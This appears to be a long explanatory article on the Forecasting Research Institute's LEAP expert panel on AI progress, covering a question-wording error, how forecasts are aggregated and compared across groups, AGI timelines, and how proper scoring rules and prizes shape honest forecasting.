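The descriptions cover what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An ability counts only if using it costs no more than paying a suitable professional for the same working time in 2025, and if the AI is about as reliable as people who do the task for a living.

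FRI asked LEAP panelists what percentage of the panel will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. In the first version of their paper, released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues described the 28% and 23% as the chances that the average expert gave to slow and rapid progress.

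Those are different claims. A pollster who expects a party to win 23% of the vote isn't giving it a 23% chance of winning the election. For a panelist, the expected share of votes for "rapid" depends on three beliefs:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the chance that progress is rapid, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it is, and b is the share who would choose "rapid" if progress is slower. The four invented forecasters below would all answer 24%.

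| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress (p) | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens (a) | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't (b) | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 24% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| Chloe | 40% | 45% | 10% | 24% |
| Dev | 0% | Not needed | 24% | 24% |

Only Ana's answer equals her probability of rapid progress, because she expects every panelist to recognise rapid progress if it happens and none to see it otherwise. Dev thinks rapid progress is impossible but expects almost a quarter of the panel to disagree with him.

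The formula also works in reverse. If the experts who averaged 23% all thought that 90% of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened and 10% would report it even if it hadn't, their average probability of rapid progress was about 16%. If they instead expected 60% and 5%, it was about 33%. FRI didn't ask for these beliefs, so nobody can recover the probability from the answers.

The panelists are likely to split their votes even if they agree on the facts. By 2030, AI could match the description of rapid progress in software and the one of slow progress in housework, and each panelist would have to decide which field matters more.

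### The correction

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the problem soon after FRI released the paper. The pseudonymous writer titotal gave the fullest explanation on the same site, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and found that FRI had described the question in different ways. The paper's main text presented the answers as the chance of rapid progress. A footnote implied that FRI had asked for the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". In the survey itself, FRI had asked what share of the panel would choose it.

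The chance that the panel will choose "rapid" can also differ from the chance that progress will be rapid. In titotal's example, a forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. The forecaster thinks the panel is 90% likely to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% likely if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 36%.

If FRI's researchers could mix up the questions, panelists probably did too. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and FRI did not restate the question at the end. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said on the forum that he had misread the question.

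FRI corrected the three passages that titotal had identified. The paper now gives 23% as the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The text now matches the question, but the correction can't show how panelists understood it. The average combines, in unknown proportions, answers from panelists who read the question correctly and answers from those who entered their own probability of rapid progress, which is how FRI first described the figure.

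FRI's researchers told titotal that they asked forecasters to predict the panel's vote because they wanted a question they could score, and people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger also argued that a forecast of the panel's view can be more useful than one person's opinion. A stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happens, but could still predict accurately what everyone else will say. As titotal replied, a single answer can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel.

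Karger added that the error had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which has other support. That is fair, and titotal agreed that the mistake didn't invalidate the rest of the paper. But the flawed question was one of the few, out of 18, about AI progress as a whole, and readers were likely to quote it.

As a remedy, titotal proposed asking panelists for their own probabilities of the scenarios, and then asking them to predict how the panel will vote. FRI could score the predictions about the vote and report the probabilities as opinions. The extra questions would take more of the panelists' time, but would show whether they had understood the difference between the two.

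Bouchard also objected, in a comment on titotal's post in December 2025, that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. It has robots loading dishwashers by 2030, while the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes still had to choose "slow" as the best match. The 28% therefore covers everything from that scenario to no progress at all, just as the 23% covers anything faster than the rapid scenario. Murphy and colleagues' first version had described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels, which is inconsistent with robots loading dishwashers by 2030.

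The vote's result will also depend on who is on the panel. FRI told panelists in Wave 1 that 40% of its experts were computer scientists and 10% were economists. Over the first three waves, the actual shares by job were 22% and 20%. FRI promised to recruit a panel with the stated mix if the membership changes significantly, but it didn't define "significantly". The effect is probably small, since the expert groups mostly gave similar forecasts.

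FRI's researchers have since asked about similar matters more clearly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a separate survey with several of the same authors, used similar scenarios but asked people for their own probability of each. The average economist gave moderate and rapid progress a combined 61.4%. Readers can interpret that number directly as a probability, but nobody can score it without first agreeing on which scenario came true.

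In LEAP's eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. FRI reports that the median expert said 80%. The question has a clear threshold, but the outcome still depends on the panel's opinion. Settling it could require someone to keep a comparable panel going for decades, and FRI has promised only three years. The definition also varied. Panelists judged whether AI could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, but a footnote in FRI's summary gives the standard as the best human performance.

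### An event just outside the criteria

Even a clear question can miss the event that readers care about. In Wave 9, FRI asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

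The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. FRI was right to keep to its criteria. If organisers widen a question after the event, forecasters have to predict the organisers' reaction as well as the event itself. But forecasters who had expected governments to intervene soon were given no credit when a major intervention came two days after the survey closed.

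FRI could have avoided this by asking two questions, one about blocking a release and another about any government order that limits access to a model. FRI would then have settled the broader question immediately and left the narrower one open.

### Checking a question before asking it

Organisers can catch most of these problems before a survey opens, and anyone judging a panel can run the same checks on its published questions.

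- Settle the question for last year. If nobody can find last year's figure, they will probably struggle to find the one for 2030.
- Ask a few people outside the project to explain the question in their own words, and to say what an answer of 20% would mean.
- Recalculate every background figure from its source, and make sure it measures the same thing as the question.
- Decide what will happen if the source closes, changes its method or revises its old figures.
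- List events that would almost count, and decide now whether each one should.
- Look for opposite beliefs that lead to the same answer. If there are any, add a question that separates them.
- If panelists will decide the outcome, fix who votes and how much weight each group gets. Ask separately for each forecaster's own view.
- Include at least one date within the next year or two.
- Write the sentence that will report the result, and compare it with the question word by word.

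## Reading a wave: typical forecasts, disagreement and changes of mind

The most quoted figure from a LEAP wave is the median expert's forecast. To find it, FRI sorts the experts' answers from lowest to highest and takes the middle one, allowing for the weights. A few extreme answers barely affect it. If five experts forecast 5%, 10%, 18%, 30% and 90%, the median is 18% and the average is about 31%. If the highest forecast were 60% instead of 90%, the average would fall to about 25%, but the median would still be 18%.

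FRI calculates the median separately for each question, so the median expert on working hours may give one of the highest forecasts for electricity. Combining several medians into one story about 2030 is therefore risky, because perhaps no panelist believes all of it.

Median forecasts for a set of scenarios also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which total 50%. For this reason FRI reports averages for its question on the three scenarios and its question on AI's impact by 2040.

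Experts sometimes disagree even about the direction of change, and the median doesn't show this. In Wave 1, the median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the US to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, but a quarter of experts expected a fall of at least 4%, and another quarter expected a rise of at least 5%. Those with low forecasts tended to argue that language models are well suited to writing and analysing data, which is what many office workers do. Those with high forecasts often replied that earlier technologies had changed white-collar work without shrinking it.

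Readers who look only at a low median can also miss a large group with high forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers Wave 4, from late 2025, in which panelists forecast AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 33% of the problems by the end of 2030, but a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60%.

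FRI's blog posts lead with medians, so the full results are worth reading. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the full report on Wave 5 gives a very different picture from the blog post. That wave covered when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its advice to read past the summary is sound.

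### Three ranges around one forecast

The median expert forecast that 18% of US working hours would be AI-assisted in 2030. Murphy and colleagues give three ranges around this forecast that look alike but measure different things.

| Range | How FRI gets it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | Takes the middle half of the experts' 50th percentiles | Disagreement between experts |
| 9% to 28% | Takes the median of the experts' 25th percentiles and the median of their 75th percentiles | How unsure a typical expert is |
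| 7.3% to 34.6% | Pools every expert's whole forecast and takes the middle half | Both together |

The first two ranges nearly match by coincidence. If every expert had answered 18% but been very unsure, the first range would be a single point and the second would still be wide. If each expert had instead been certain of a different number, the first range would be wide and both ends of the second would equal the median.

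To calculate the third range, FRI needs a complete forecast from each expert, and each expert has given only three numbers. It fills in the rest in three steps:

1. It fits a smooth curve to each expert's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For a share, which must lie between 0% and 100%, it uses a type called a beta curve. For an amount such as investment, which has a floor but no ceiling, it uses a gamma curve. The computer tries different shapes and keeps the one whose percentiles come closest to the expert's.
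2. It mixes the curves. In effect, the computer picks an expert at random, with heavily weighted experts more likely to come up, and then picks a number at random from that expert's curve. It does this many times.
3. It sorts the numbers. For working hours, a quarter fell below 7.3% and a quarter above 34.6%.

The pooled range shows the spread of opinion, but it isn't the panel's best forecast. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that pooling forecasts can make the combined forecast less reliable even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Each person's range already allows for their own errors. The differences between people make the pooled forecast wider still, so the truth would land in its middle half more than half the time.

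### The weak tails

FRI had no answers below the 25th percentile or above the 75th for this question, so the outer half of each curve depends on the type of curve FRI chose. That choice can matter a lot for extreme outcomes.

For example, the median expert's three percentiles for private investment in AI worldwide in 2030 were $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. A gamma curve fitted to those numbers gives about a 0.4% chance that investment will exceed $1 trillion. A lognormal curve, another common choice for amounts of money, fits about as well and gives about 1.5%. We can't tell from the experts' answers which is closer to what they believe.

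Readers who care about extreme outcomes can look for questions specifically about them. In Wave 10, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that the median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%, a figure nobody had to estimate from the shape of a curve.

### How much is doubt and how much is disagreement

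FRI also uses the pooled forecasts to compare how unsure the experts are with how much they disagree. It measures spread by the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. A standard rule of probability splits the variance in two:

total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of the forecasters' means

In an invented panel of two forecasters, Eve's curve has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 6 points, and Farid's has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 14 points. Their variances are 36 and 196, which average 116. Each mean is 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance of the means is 100. The total variance is 216, of which individual uncertainty accounts for 54% and disagreement for 46%.

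LEAP's experts had a similar split on working hours in 2030, with individual uncertainty accounting for 53% of the variance and disagreement for 47%. The pooled standard deviation was 22 points. Knowing which expert to trust would remove the disagreement but still leave a typical standard deviation of about 16 points.

Experts were less sure about later years, and their disagreement grew even faster than their individual uncertainty. For the end of 2025, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance. Between the 2025 and 2030 forecasts, the part of the standard deviation due to individual uncertainty rose from about 5 points to 16, while the part due to disagreement rose from about 3 points to 15.

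Across all percentile questions in the first three waves, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the variance for experts and 37% for the public. These shares are less precise than they look, because variance squares each value's distance from the mean. That gives the most influence to the most distant values, which come from the unreliable tails of the curves.

The split between each panelist's uncertainty and disagreement among panelists doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions. A panelist who gives an event a 60% chance has expressed all of their uncertainty in that number, so differences between panelists' answers show only disagreement.

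### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups in the first three waves using 14 questions where answers in one direction clearly mean more AI progress. These questions produced 68 forecasts, counting each date and percentile separately. For each forecast, they tested whether two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain.

They also measured the size of the difference by pairing every expert with every member of the other group. The expert lead in the table is the share of pairs in which the expert predicted more progress, minus the share in which the expert predicted less.

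| Group compared with experts | No clear difference | Less progress | More progress | Expert lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69% | 26% | 4% | 9.8 points |
| Public | 9% | 71% | 21% | 16 points |

A lead of 16 points is modest. If there are no ties, the expert predicts more progress in 58 of every 100 pairs and the member of the public in the other 42.

In the table, the superforecasters look much closer to the experts than the public does, partly because the groups differ in size. Statistical tests can detect smaller differences in larger groups. A 14-point difference between the experts and about 60 superforecasters on one drug-discovery forecast was not statistically significant, but an 8.5-point difference between the experts and more than 1,000 members of the public on a forecast about driverless taxis was significant.

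A few questions also account for many of the differences. Experts and superforecasters differed clearly on 21 of the 68 forecasts. Six came from the question on driverless taxis, because it covered two dates and three percentiles. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters. All three forecasts on which superforecasters predicted more progress than experts were about drug sales in 2040. The median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs, and the median expert expected 25%.

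The public usually expected less progress than the experts did. Its median forecast for AI-assisted working hours in 2030 was 10%, and its forecast for the best FrontierMath score was 50%, compared with the experts' 75%. But it expected AI-discovered drugs to arrive sooner, forecasting that they would make up 2.5% of sales in 2027, while the experts forecast 1.6%.

The four kinds of expert gave similar answers. Comparing each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts gives 408 comparisons, of which 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common idea that economists are sceptical about AI and people in the industry are enthusiastic. The groups may still differ moderately, because each has only about 70 to 120 members and the tests would miss differences of that size. The result is also weak evidence about the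 leading labs, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### What later waves changed

In Wave 4, experts and superforecasters again gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, experts usually predicted more progress. For example, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 86 for the median superforecaster and 83 for the median member of the public. But the public was the least cautious group when FRI asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. Its median was 2031, compared with 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters.

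By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer looked more cautious than experts on the broadest questions. In Wave 8, they gave almost the same forecast as experts for AI's impact by 2040, and slightly earlier dates for artificial general intelligence and for AI handling long software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.

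These questions differ from those in the first three waves, so the answers don't prove that superforecasters have changed their general outlook. The question on AI's impact by 2040 is better evidence, because FRI had asked the same people before.

In wave 10, the groups also differed about the effects of AI progress. FRI asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress, so that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree about its effects. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. Superforecasters and the public expected a smaller difference between the two scenarios, so they seem to think better AI would do less to reduce these deaths, whatever pace of progress they expect.

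### The question FRI asked twice

For the question on AI's impact by 2040, each panelist divides 100% among levels 5 to 10 of Nate Silver's scale. The panelist's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. The table shows the averages for people who answered both times.

| Group | Wave 1 | Wave 8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
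| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The actual changes were uneven, though 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer.

The outcomes they considered most likely also changed. The share of experts who gave the highest probability to level 8, the level of electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from level 7, the level of credit cards, in Wave 1 to level 8 by Wave 8.

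Experts moved much less towards the most extreme outcomes. In Wave 1, they gave on average a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8, and a 32% chance that it would reach at least level 9, which includes the printing press. In Wave 8, the averages were about 70% and 35%. Each average covers everyone who answered that wave, so some of the change may come from members who left.

FRI's summary of the wave gives no margin of error for the changes, but we can estimate one. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.9 levels, since 26% of people moved by more than a level. The margin of error would then be about 0.12 levels for the experts' average and 0.24 for that of the superforecasters, who were a smaller group. Both averages rose by more than their margins, so random variation between individuals probably doesn't explain the rises.

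Copying one another can't fully explain why the panelists changed their forecasts. They had been able to see the Wave 1 results, and the gap between experts and superforecasters narrowed from 0.36 levels to 0.17. But the experts moved up, and they would have moved down if both groups had moved towards a shared middle.

### When the panel expects artificial general intelligence

In Wave 8, FRI also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

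- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Panelists then forecast the year, assuming that this would happen. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

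The median answer to the second question, 2050, assumes that the panel eventually agrees, but the median expert gave a 20% chance that it never will. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would therefore see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%) and a 20% chance by 2039. Their overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057, assuming that it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This is only a rough guide, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

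The forecast for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047. AI Impacts asked different people about machines that could do every task, including physical ones, and combined their answers by a different method, so we can't treat the difference between 2047 and 2050 as a change of opinion. We can use LEAP to see how views on AGI are changing only after FRI asks its own question again.

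### Telling a change of mind from other changes

A group's typical forecast can change for reasons other than new beliefs. Members may have left, which is why FRI compared the same people in Waves 1 and 8. The wording or background information may also have changed. Zhang and colleagues got much shorter timelines just by asking for years instead of probabilities, so even a small edit can shift forecasts in a way that looks like a large change of opinion.

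LEAP's question on working hours poses this problem, because the revised baseline is about twice the one panelists saw. If FRI repeats the question with the new baseline, forecasts may rise even if nobody has learned anything about AI. If it keeps the old one, it will knowingly mislead panelists. It could instead show each version to a random half of the panel. The difference between the halves would be the effect of the baseline, and forecasts from the half that saw the old version could be compared fairly with the 2025 forecasts.

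The same problem can arise when forecasters change their data. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has described how its forecasts moved over three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had expected that by late 2029 AI companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than give up AI for software engineering. He moved that date to mid-2028. The reasons included results from newly tested models, which are new evidence about AI, and a switch to a new version of METR's measure of task length. To see how much the new measure mattered, the group could apply it to the older models alone and check how far the forecast moves.

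People's answers can also change when their beliefs haven't. Someone who divides 100% among six levels is unlikely to choose the same numbers nine months later. People whose first answer was unusually high will tend to give a lower one the second time, and those whose first answer was unusually low will tend to give a higher one. This kind of variation probably explains some of the large moves in both directions in Wave 8. FRI could measure it by asking a few members the same question again after two weeks, when little about AI should have changed.

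FRI repeated its question about 2040 nine months later, which left AI less time to have an effect. A forecaster who had seen no more progress than expected had no reason to raise their answer, so a rise suggests that panelists were surprised by how fast AI was improving or spreading.

### Why steady revisions suggest slow updating

A forecaster who raises the same probability wave after wave may seem to be learning. More often, they should have made a larger change at the start. A good forecast already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn:

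forecast today = average of the forecasts you might hold later

If you say 20% today but expect to say 30% next year, you already believe that 20% is too low. The possible rises and falls in your average forecast at the next revision should cancel out when each is weighted by its probability.

This limits how often a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities can rise far. Suppose someone says 20% on each of 100 questions, so about 20 of the events should happen. If their probability later reaches 50% on 60 of those questions, about 30 of those 60 events should happen, which means the original 20% was too low. The forecaster should reach 50% on at most 40 of the questions, since half of 40 is 20.

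A run of small changes in one direction can be correct. Each year without a major earthquake, the chance of one before 2040 should fall a little, because there is less time left. A good forecaster will make many small cuts and, if an earthquake happens, one large jump to 100%. Organisers should therefore compare the size of the changes as well as count how many go up or down. If people who raised a forecast in one wave raise it further, on average, in the next, they are probably reacting too slowly.

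Organisers also need to track individual experts, because a group's average can drift even if nobody is slow to update. For example, ten experts might each learn a different piece of evidence that AI will advance quickly, and each raise their forecast from 20% to 30%. When they share what they know, all ten raise it to 60%. The average has risen twice, but each expert responded correctly to what they knew at the time.

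FRI needs at least three rounds of the same question to run this test, and it has two for the question about AI's impact by 2040. It could get an earlier hint by asking panelists what they expect to answer next year. A panelist who expects to give a higher forecast then should probably raise their forecast now.

Even several rises in a row on one question would be weak evidence of slow updating, because panelists see much of the same news. Three unexpectedly strong years for AI could raise 200 careful forecasts three times. To tell slow updating from a run of surprises, FRI would have to find the same people making the same mistake on many questions whose answers depend on different events.

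## Scoring forecasts as the answers arrive

When a question resolves, FRI can score every forecast on it. Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score for probabilities, pinball loss for percentiles and squared error for single numbers. Lower scores are better on all three. Each is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best score, on average, by reporting what they believe.

Some simple rules lack this property. The linear score is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would score 0.58 on average by saying so (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but 0.70 by claiming to be certain. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, lists the linear score among the improper rules that people still commonly use.

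### The Brier score

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, forecasters gave the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models posed. It raised three of them. Epoch AI published the median forecasts, which give these scores:

| Rating that OpenAI raised | Median forecast | Brier score |
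|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 30% | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 |

The median forecasts scored 0.26 on average, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. They did so even though they favored the correct outcome on two questions out of three.

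To see why honesty pays, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is b but reports p. Their average score will be:

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and (p − b)² is zero only when p equals b. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, and 0.25 by reporting either 50% or 90%.

### Pinball loss

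Pinball loss, which LEAP calls the S-score, charges a different rate for forecasts that are too low and forecasts that are too high. For a percentile t, written as a fraction:

- if the outcome is above the forecast, loss = t × (outcome − forecast)
- if the outcome is below the forecast, loss = (1 − t) × (forecast − outcome)

LEAP, for example, asked experts what share of US working hours would be assisted by generative AI at the end of 2025. The median expert's three percentiles were 2.5%, 4% and 6%. Todd puts the outcome at 5.7%.

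| Percentile | Forecast | Miss | Rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 2.5% | 3.2 points too low | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 50th | 4% | 1.7 points too low | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 75th | 6% | 0.3 points too high | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The average loss is about 0.58. A more confident forecaster who answered 3.5%, 4% and 4.5% would have scored 0.77, because the outcome was well above their 75th percentile. A very unsure one who answered 1%, 4% and 12% would have scored 1.20. All three gave the same central forecast, so their scores differ only because of how sure they were.

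Because the rates are unequal, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the 75th percentile they actually believe. If a forecaster raises a 75th-percentile forecast by a tiny step, the loss falls by 0.75 of the step when the outcome is above the forecast and rises by 0.25 of the step when it is below. At their true 75th percentile, they believe the outcome has a 25% chance of being above and a 75% chance of being below, so the expected decrease and increase cancel out (0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75 × 0.25). A larger move in either direction would make the expected score worse.

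### What the work-hours miss means

The 5.7% figure is consistent with the survey that FRI planned to use. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) announced a public tracker based on their quarterly survey of American workers. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of working hours spent using generative AI in this survey rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

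Most experts' forecasts were too low, with at least three quarters giving a central forecast of 5.1% or less. But FRI had shown them a 2024 baseline of 2.0%, about half the revised figure of 4.1%. The median expert therefore expected the share to double, whereas it grew by about 39% from the revised baseline. An expert who expected it to double from 4.1% would have forecast 8.2%, 2.5 points too high.

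The panel underestimated the level of AI adoption and may have overestimated its growth. FRI should still score the forecasts under the rules it announced, but the miss is not clear evidence that experts underestimate how quickly people adopt AI.

### Squared error

Squared error = (forecast − outcome)²

In the same AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the best AI score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, and the result was 82%, for a squared error of 20², or 400. For SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%, for a squared error of about 50. The Cybench miss was less than three times as large, but its squared error was about eight times as large, so one or two large misses can decide a ranking.

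A forecaster minimises the expected squared error by reporting the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, which may differ from the outcome they think most likely. Suppose a LEAP member sees an 80% chance that 20% of the panel will call hallucination a serious limitation in 2030, and a 20% chance that 70% will. Reporting the average, 30%, gives an expected squared error of 400, while reporting the most likely figure, 20%, gives 500. Organisers should explain this to panelists, because many people asked for a "best estimate" will give the most likely value.

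### Putting easy and hard questions on one scale

Organisers can't simply add up these scores. If investment is measured in billions of dollars, a forecast that misses by $50 billion has a squared error of 2,500, which would outweigh hundreds of Brier scores. Questions also differ in difficulty, so a Brier score of 0.10 is excellent on a question where everyone else scored 0.40 but poor on one where everyone else scored 0.02.

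FRI normalises scores when it calculates prizes. In its other projects it has often done this with the mean and the standard deviation, after trimming extreme values or pulling them in:

normalised score = (member's score − panel's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the panel's scores

If the panel averages 0.05 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.04, a member who scores 0.03 gets a normalised score of −0.5. On a hard question where the average is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.20, a score of 0.30 also becomes −0.5, so the member has done equally well on both relative to the panel.

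Normalising can weaken the incentive to be honest, though. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) gives the standard result that a strictly proper score stays strictly proper when you multiply it by a positive constant and add another constant. That result doesn't cover dividing by the standard deviation of the panel's scores, because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

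If a panel's members forecast 5%, 10% and 15% for an event that doesn't happen, they all score well and the standard deviation of their scores is about 0.008. If the event does happen, the standard deviation is about 0.073, nine times as large. Dividing scores by the standard deviation therefore makes the same error count about one-ninth as much when the event happens. If the panel is too large for one member to affect the standard deviation, a new member who believes the probability is 20% would get the best expected score by reporting about 3%. The percentage improvement over a simple baseline has the same flaw, and *Forecasting* lists it as improper too.

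Murphy and colleagues left the full method for a later update, so FRI may avoid this problem. One solution is to set the divisor before the outcome is known, for example from the spread of the forecasts. Subtracting the panel's average is harmless even though it depends on the outcome, because a member can't change how everyone else scored.

### Missed questions

LEAP members can join late, skip questions or leave. FRI makes a member's exposure to prizes proportional to the share of questions they answer, and promises that answering another question will never reduce their chance of winning. This means members don't have to skip hard questions to protect a good average, which is a common reason for skipping them.

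Measuring skill requires a different rule. Suppose one member answers 10 of 40 questions and beats the panel by 0.4 standard deviations on average, while another answers all 40 and beats it by 0.3. Ranking by average puts the first member ahead on much less evidence. If the organisers instead fill each gap with the panel's average score, the first member's lead over the panel drops to 0.1. This method is cautious, but it treats every skipped question as an average forecast.

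Comparing the two only on questions both answered avoids this, but if experts skip questions because they have inside information, their scores will still leave out the subjects they know best.

### Why a big prize can reward exaggeration

According to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021), organisers outside the laboratory rarely pay forecasters in proportion to a proper score. They usually rank the forecasters and pay the top few, which changes the goal from being accurate to finishing first.

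In a hypothetical panel, 100 equally skilled people compete for a single large prize. They all see a 20% chance that AI will advance much faster than usual this year, and each of the 40 questions is about an event that will happen only if it does. An honest member forecasts 20% on every question and has about a 1% chance of winning. If nobody else tries the same thing, a member who forecasts 90% on every question will win outright if AI surges, so their chance is about 20%. Their expected Brier score is 0.65, worse than the honest members' 0.16, but they lose no prize money by finishing last instead of second because only first place wins.

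Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) adds that the distortion grows as the number of questions shrinks, and that the prospect of finishing in the top 2% and becoming a superforecaster can encourage extreme forecasts just as money can.

Organisers can keep a single prize and still reward honesty by drawing the winner in a lottery. If scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, each of N members could have this chance of winning:

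chance = (1 + own score − average score of the others) ÷ N

Equal improvements in a member's score raise their chance of winning by equal amounts, so an honest forecast is again the best one. But the incentive is weak. In a panel of 100, a member who scores 0.9 when the others average 0.8 has a 1.1% chance of winning, compared with 1% for an average member.

Paying each member directly for their score is simpler, but people who dislike risk may move their forecasts towards the middle to make their pay more predictable. According to *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (2016), proper scoring rules typically don't produce accurate answers from risk-averse people. This is probably a minor problem when the prizes are small compared with the $2,000 a year LEAP pays its experts.

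### Calibration

Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, applies to percentiles too. A quarter of outcomes should fall below a well-calibrated forecaster's 25th percentile, and half should fall between their 25th and 75th.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still not be useful. The three invented forecasters below answer the same 100 questions, split into two sets of 50. Ten of the events happen in set A and 30 in set B, for a total of 40.

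| Forecaster | Forecast for set A | Forecast for set B | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gail | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Hugo | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Iris | 10% | 70% | 0.21 |

Gail is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones. Hugo is also perfectly calibrated, and he can. Iris separates the two sets as well as Hugo does but is overconfident about both. The Brier score combines the two qualities:

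Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + difficulty

Difficulty here is 0.24, the score for giving every event a probability of 40%, the overall rate. Hugo gains 0.04 for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen. Iris gains the same 0.04 but loses 0.01 for poor calibration, which still leaves her ahead of Gail. Statisticians usually call discrimination "resolution", which is confusing on a panel where that word means settling a question. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt that tells AI models to aim for both discrimination and calibration.

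Judging one person's calibration takes a lot of questions. If someone gives 20 unrelated events a 70% chance, about 14 should happen, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. LEAP will need years to collect 20 resolved forecasts near 70% from each member. Pooling all members' forecasts gives a much larger sample, but those forecasts concern the same few events.

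### Telling skill from luck

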